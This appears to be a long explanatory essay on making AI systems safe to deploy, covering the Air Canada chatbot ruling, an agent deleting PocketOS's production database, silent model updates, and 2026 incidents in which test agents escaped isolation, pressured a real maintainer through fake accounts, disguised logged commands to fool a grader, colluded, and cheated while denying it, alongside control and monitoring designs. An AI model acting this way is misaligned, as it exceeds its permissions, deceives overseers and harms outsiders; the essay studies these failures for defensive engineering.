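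For code, a program can do much of the checking. Suppose an agent writes a correct function on 70 percent of its attempts, and the tests reject every incorrect version. If the attempts are independent, the agent has a 97 percent chance of producing a correct version within three attempts. If it always fails on the same 30 percent of tasks, further attempts do not help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency, meaning how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task, separately from average success.

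Retrying does not help with errors that the tests miss. Suppose 70 of every 100 attempts are correct and the tests pass one incorrect version in ten. Then 70 correct and 3 incorrect versions pass, so about 4 percent of the accepted code is wrong, and retrying does not change this share. The company should also keep the tests where the agent cannot edit them. It should run new code on a copy of its data, because restoring the old version of a program does not restore customer records that the new version deleted.

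### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week of booking, and did not get the reduction.

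Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

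The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, but describes it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better.

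Air Canada also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have been a language model. This makes little difference to the reasoning, because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other text on the site.

In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Correcting one answer after a complaint leaves other wrong answers in place, including those nobody has complained about. Google's guide calls such unnoticed errors "background errors". User feedback rarely reveals them, so the company has to look for them, for instance by checking a random sample of conversations against its policies every week.

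### Measures for answers people rely on

Air Canada's chatbot linked to its source, but Moffatt was still misled. An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that sources help, but not much. Showing sources without an explanation worked best, but even then only 31.8 percent of participants' answers were right when the model's answer was wrong. The figure was 21.8 percent when participants saw neither, and 17.2 percent when they saw an explanation without sources, probably because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

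Showing sources also has drawbacks. Participants took longer on the task and preferred answers that included an explanation as well. The researchers warn that if the model is much more accurate than its users, showing sources alone can lead to lower overall accuracy than showing sources with an explanation. Sources are therefore a reasonable aid for someone researching a topic, but a poor main safeguard for a customer who wants to know whether they can get a refund.

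A company that knows its own refund policy can check the model's answers itself. The model could identify which policy a customer is asking about, and ordinary software could then display the approved wording from a database. This would prevent the model from inventing a policy, though it might still choose the wrong one. A few lines of code could also compare the travel date with the application date and reject any answer that promised a refund to a customer who applied after travelling.

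The chatbot should decline to answer when it is too unsure. If a call to an employee costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $650, then under the abstention rule for monitors the chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 99.2 percent. The *AA-Omniscience* results suggest that the choice of model affects how often the chatbot declines when there is no extra check.

Declining to answer is useful only if the customer can then get help another way. Microsoft's design guidance recommends setting an uncertainty threshold at which the product switches to another automated method or to a person. For refunds, the automated method might be a form with fixed questions. Microsoft also lists ways the handover can fail, such as happening too late or leaving people unsure how to take over. Google's guide asks designers to give whoever takes over all the information they need. An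 employee should therefore receive the conversation and the unanswered question, so that a grieving customer does not have to start again.

A person can also miss the problem. Moffatt called Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate reduced fare, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying before travel.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

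In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database while working on a routine task. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to run their operations, and the production database held the live data they depend on. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Models that act against instructions are a problem in their own right, but a product should not depend on an instruction alone to protect its database.

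PocketOS kept the database with a hosting company called Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. The agent used the token to send a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface, or API.

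A person who deleted the same data on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Through the API, the deletion took effect immediately and also made the backups seem to be gone. Another customer had already lost a database through the API on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

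Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data and changed its product. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that it would now also delay deletions through the API by 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the company also delayed the deletion of backups and planned to show more clearly how much access each token gives.

Railway already had a good preview system called "staged changes", which lets users review changes and discard any of them before they take effect, but the agent took a route that bypassed it. A delay protects data better if it is built into the deletion itself, because it then applies to every route, including ones the designers never expected an agent to use.

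Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion, because a token that works only in the test environment cannot delete the production database. In an earlier case reported by Fortune (2025), an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze. An agent limited to predefined tools can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that such an agent cannot go rogue.

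A preview also has to show the right information. The agent's command identified the data only by a string of letters and digits, which would have meant little to a person approving it. A useful preview would show the database's name, that it is in production, how many records it contains, and when somebody last used it.

### What undo cannot do

Asking a person to approve every action would soon turn approval into a formality. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how reversible they are. By default, the software asks for approval of actions in the three least reversible classes, R2 to R4, and leaves the rest to existing rules. An action's class depends on the system around it. For example, deleting a Railway database was reversible through the dashboard but not through the API, though the action had the same name in both.

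Some effects remain after an undo. People who have read a public message still know what it said after its author deletes it, and restoring PocketOS's data did not give back the 30 hours its customers had lost. A 48-hour window also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Someone will notice a missing production database within minutes, but a missing archive of old invoices may go unnoticed until the tax return is due.

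Undoing an agent's work can create new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) studied software that saves an agent's state at intervals and restores an earlier state when something goes wrong. The researchers replayed 347 recorded tasks on five such systems and found that recovery failures were common, partly because effects outside the agent persisted. For example, if an agent pays a customer's refund and then crashes, and the software restores it to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. One remedy is to give each refund a unique number so that the payment system can reject a duplicate.

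The paper also cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 percent reported losing revenue because of agent failures. Businesses evidently use undo regularly, but the survey cannot show how much damage it prevented. A hosting company could estimate this better by counting the deletions its customers cancel within the 48 hours.

Individuals need the same protection. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Software that moves deleted files to a recycle bin and keeps earlier versions would make this kind of mistake easy to undo.

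### When the supplier changes the model

The grocery company can lock its robot's software at the version it tested. But it usually rents its language model, which runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change the model after the company has tested it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use the term "silent updates" for changes that affect what users see without a public notice tied to a named version and date. The supplier may change the model itself, its hidden instructions, the filters around it, or the rules for choosing which model handles a request.

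If a product calls a model by a general name, the model behind that name may change from one month to the next. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to.

The supplier may also divide requests between models. In July 2026, when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 on office tasks, Anthropic's safety filter sent about 18 percent of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A model can also behave differently depending on the service used to reach it. *The name is not the model* describes a model available through two services. On one, about one in ten refusals cited a rule that was not in the model's logged instructions, while on the other none did.

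A 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, examined whether customers could connect a published safety evaluation to the model they were using. It covered the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 providers met the full standard, which required them to name the exact version they had evaluated, show customers which version was answering them, and explain when a change would lead to a new evaluation.

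The audit also included four small tests of models in use. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service that ran the model, the language of the request and the date; one test repeated questions over 30 days. The researchers could not determine the causes because no public information links the running system to a particular evaluated version. The tests are too limited to show how often such variation causes harm.

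Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result for their nine developers. Most publish detailed safety evaluations, but none lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one that was evaluated. The hosting company Replicate does better, identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents so that customers can confirm they are still using the version they tested.

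Until more suppliers do this, a company can ask for a dated version where one exists and keep testing it. If its chatbot gets 2 percent of refund questions wrong and the company runs 300 test questions every day, it should expect about 6 errors a day. If the alarm is set at 11 errors and errors are independent, a false alarm will occur about once every 25 days. If the error rate doubles to 4 percent, the alarm will go off on about two days in three. A much smaller increase could go unnoticed for weeks.

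*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper check, which is to track the probabilities that some suppliers report for the words a model could have produced. They vary slightly even when nothing has changed, but the company can still detect an update by tracking them. To find out whether the update made the refund answers worse, the company would then need to run its full set of questions.

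A company that stays on a dated version does not get the supplier's later corrections, and the version will eventually be retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. A company should therefore test the replacement before the retirement date, and keep its refund rules and deletion limits in software that it controls, where a new model cannot change them.

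## When safe use depends on the AI itself

The grocery company can let a language model draft emails because a bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it. If the company instead gave an agent access to its bank account, supplier contracts and source code, and asked it to run the business, few of the safeguards that protected people from the delivery robot would help.

Engineers can safely use an AI component they do not trust if they can list the hazards, the system has a safe state, something simpler or more reliable can check the AI, there is time to act on the check, and the AI's errors are not directed at the safeguards. The table applies these conditions to three systems.

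| Condition | Cruise control on a motorway | Robotaxi in a city | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards can be listed | Yes, there are few | Many can, but streets keep producing new ones | No, because its tasks are open-ended |
| A safe state exists | Yes, slowing down with the driver in control | Usually, if the car can get out of the way | Stopping is easy but leaves earlier actions in place |
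| A better check is possible | Yes, radar and a simple rule | For solid objects, but not for what people will do next | For a few actions, such as large payments |
| There is time to act | Yes, usually seconds | Usually, at low speed | Only if somebody recognises the problem |
| Errors are not directed at safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

### Why a general-purpose agent fails them

Cruise control does only one thing, so a team can anticipate most of what it might do wrong. Few hazard analyses for a personal assistant would have included a case that Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety*. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue.

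The user immediately asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. A car that stops at the kerb is usually in a safe state, but stopping an agent only prevents further actions and does not undo what it has already done.

Checking an agent's actions is easy when the limit is a simple rule. A payment system can refuse any transfer above £500, whatever its purpose. But no short program can determine whether a proposed change to someone's software is a repair or an attack. To tell the difference, a checker would need much of the agent's own ability.

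People also have less useful time to intervene with agents than the agents' pace suggests, because they can't act on a problem until they recognise it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication among the agents in May but did not recognise the wider risk. The tests continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on July 19. The staff had weeks to act, far longer than passengers in a robotaxi would have, but did not know they needed to.

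The condition about safeguards matters most. A pedestrian detector misses the same people whether or not the robot has a bumper. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. They did this to make their answers look legitimate to an automated grader, but the grader only checked whether the answers were correct.

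A safeguard's failure rate on a single attempt understates the risk from an agent that keeps looking for a way past it. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, an agent that can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the first blocked attempt ends the session, the chance is 1 percent. Bansal and colleagues' monitor reports which limit a driving system's command broke, which lets the car plan a better route, but the same kind of message could show an agent where to try next.

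### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

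In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

Much of the fault lay in how the agent was used. It could reach the public internet, open accounts and write to strangers. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more extreme methods. Nobody had told the models to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI was therefore relying on the models themselves to behave safely in a test meant to find out what they could do. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the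 common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

Cutting the internet connection would have protected the maintainer, but it would not have changed what the model tried to do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once about four signs were included, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 signs included.

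The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. Every clearly invalid justification that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

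Correcting either fault might have prevented the attack. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. The attack also might not have happened with a different model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it in the replays. AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A laboratory can do this by isolating the test, but a company that wants an agent to contribute to public software projects cannot isolate it, because the work requires internet access.

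Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration gave test models internet access, although their instructions stated that they had none. In one case, as Lu and Bengio recount, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The model's own behaviour was the last safeguard in both cases.

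### A specification for an AI that runs a company

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should learn from engineers who already build dependable things. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later he urged developers to write a real specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

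Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes's former colleagues built guidance systems for missiles and instruments for spacecraft. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in which conditions. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They also had models that predicted each device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they designed tests that could prove those models wrong.

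Nobody can write such a requirement for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. Byrnes thinks an autonomous AI entrepreneur would be so valuable because its owner would not need to know in advance what it should do. The AI would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to review.

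He thinks such an AI would still need the rigour. His colleagues could test their part for the Parker Solar Probe against heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work on its first trip into the sun's corona. Similarly, AI systems have to behave well the first time they have an opportunity to take power irreversibly. Raising their capability gradually would not remove the problem, just as someone worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere would learn little by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths.

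Byrnes therefore considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but admits he does not know how to apply them. He suspects the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation instead of its actions. He also doubts that any AI company has the capability, the culture or the time for this kind of engineering.

Achiam's proposal works better for existing products. One reader of Byrnes's post points out that a large part of safety work on chatbots is writing ever longer specifications, which cover requests for medical advice, bioweapons and much else. Another reader would aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compares that to perfecting a car on a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

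A more promising reply is that developers need to specify only what the AI must not do. STPA similarly starts from unwanted outcomes. A team can require that a machine never be outside in a thunderstorm without describing everything else it does. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys their spirit instead, Byrnes argues, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys the spirit of either.

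The replays of the July attack partly support both men. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. One explicit prohibition helped a lot, but 12 percent is still far too often. They also found a few answers that cited the maintainer's absence from the list of forbidden targets as evidence that the maintainer was not real, which is the kind of loophole Byrnes expects.

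His dilemma is weaker where something other than the AI enforces the rule. A £500 limit in the payment system holds whether or not the agent respects the limit's intent, provided the agent cannot change it or split a large payment into small ones. But no similar control can enforce "don't break the law", because no payment system can recognise every illegal contract. The reply from STPA therefore works for outcomes that an outside device can measure and prevent, but an AI running a whole company could do harm in many other ways.

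### Is alignment intractable?

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to stop trying to align opaque models because, they argue, training can never remove every rare defect. The results of 2026 are good evidence that training cannot yet remove them all, but weaker evidence that trying is futile.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool responses were fabricated.

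Other tests gave equally mixed results. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of unauthorised access to real systems and found no case as serious as the four it already knew about. That is reassuring, but Anthropic looked closely at only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough sign of internet access.

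Newer models may also behave better because they more often recognise that they are being tested. In just 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of room for rare failures. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its attack rate is about 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 similar situations a day would attack about ten times a day. The true bound is looser, because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios.

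Bloomfield and Rushby are right if "intractable" means that nobody can currently show that a model is free of dangerous defects. But their advice to stop depends on the stronger claim that work on the model cannot make dangerous behaviour much rarer. The fall from 60 to 0.3 percent is evidence against that claim, even if part of the fall happened because the model recognised the test.

### Is superintelligence remote?

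In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby gave two reasons to regard the threat from superintelligence as remote or overstated. They argued that current technology was a long way from "real intelligence", and that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence.

The first reason is less convincing than it used to be. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The following month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full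 automation, but also about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts may be wrong, but a safety engineer would not call a one-in-five chance remote. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves write that existential threats require massive assurance even when they are unlikely.

AI agents can cooperate with one another. About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Lu and Bengio report that the agents shared discoveries and divided tasks, and that some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

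Bloomfield and Rushby expect the defence against a superintelligent system to come from outside it, for instance through "coordinated destructive resistance". That would require people to recognise the danger in time and the AI not to have prepared for their response. These are two of the conditions that a general-purpose agent already fails to meet reliably. Their warning that the urgent danger was systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025 has held up better, since the incidents of 2026 involved systems roughly that powerful.

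### Designs that combine both aims

Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind these incidents into ten kinds. Five are mainly weaknesses in the system around the model, such as poor monitoring. Two are mainly weaknesses in the model itself, and three involve both. Their proposed design therefore addresses both the model and the system around it.

An agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. A separate model called a Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other checks confirm that the agent has permission and is acting on the right target. Software around the agent then compares the results with limits people have set. It can allow the action, require a new plan, refer the decision to a person or start a fallback.

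The Predictor comes from Bengio's "Scientist AI" research. Its developers want to train it only to estimate what the evidence supports, with no reward for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it should have no incentive to mislead them. Its training data would also record who made each statement, so that a company's claim that its product is safe counts as evidence of what the company said, not of safety. If this works, the Predictor would provide a check whose errors are not attempts to mislead the people relying on it. Lu and Bengio describe the design but do not report tests of it, and a Predictor with no incentive to deceive can still be wrong about whether a patch is harmless.

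Their design also includes a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so the agent cannot tamper with it. Having the actions helps because the monitor does not have to rely on the agent's reasoning. In one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, the model's reasoning justified what it was doing.

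Using many copies of the agent to watch one another is less promising, because copies of one model share its defects, and adding copies does not remove them. This limits a suggestion from a reader of Byrnes's post that if 99.9 percent of copies behave well, engineers could build a reliable whole from them, as they do with other unreliable parts. Copies can also influence each other. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent noted in its reasoning that the action was out of scope, then continued, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

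The table shows what a safety case could claim for each kind of design.

| Design | Possible claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict isolation | The agent cannot cause certain harms, however the model behaves | A wrong setting or an unknown flaw in the isolation |
| Alignment alone | Harmful attempts were rarer than a stated rate in tests | Different behaviour outside tests, or a new version of the model |
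| Alignment with limited permissions and outside checks | Harm requires both a harmful attempt and a failure of the controls | One cause behind both |
| Alignment for an AI with full control of a company | Nothing comparable yet | |

The combined claim is the strongest that developers can currently support for a useful agent, but the benefits of training and controls do not simply multiply. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000 and the controls stop 99 percent of attempts, so one task in a million ends in harm. Training then reduces the attempts to one task in 100,000. If the model's reasoning presents the action as harmless in most of the remaining attempts, a control that reads the reasoning might stop only half of them. One task in 200,000 would then end in harm, five times the rate before training.

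The grocery company can still use a capable agent if it divides the work so that the conditions hold again. The agent could compare suppliers and prepare orders, while ordinary software caps its weekly spending and holds payments to new suppliers for a day. The agent could also write code in an isolated copy of the system, with no accounts for contacting strangers, and a person could decide what to release. Each limit removes some of the benefit of autonomy. If the company wants the agent to invent its next line of business and run it without supervision, the company cannot write all the limits in advance and would have to rely on the model's alignment in situations no test has covered.
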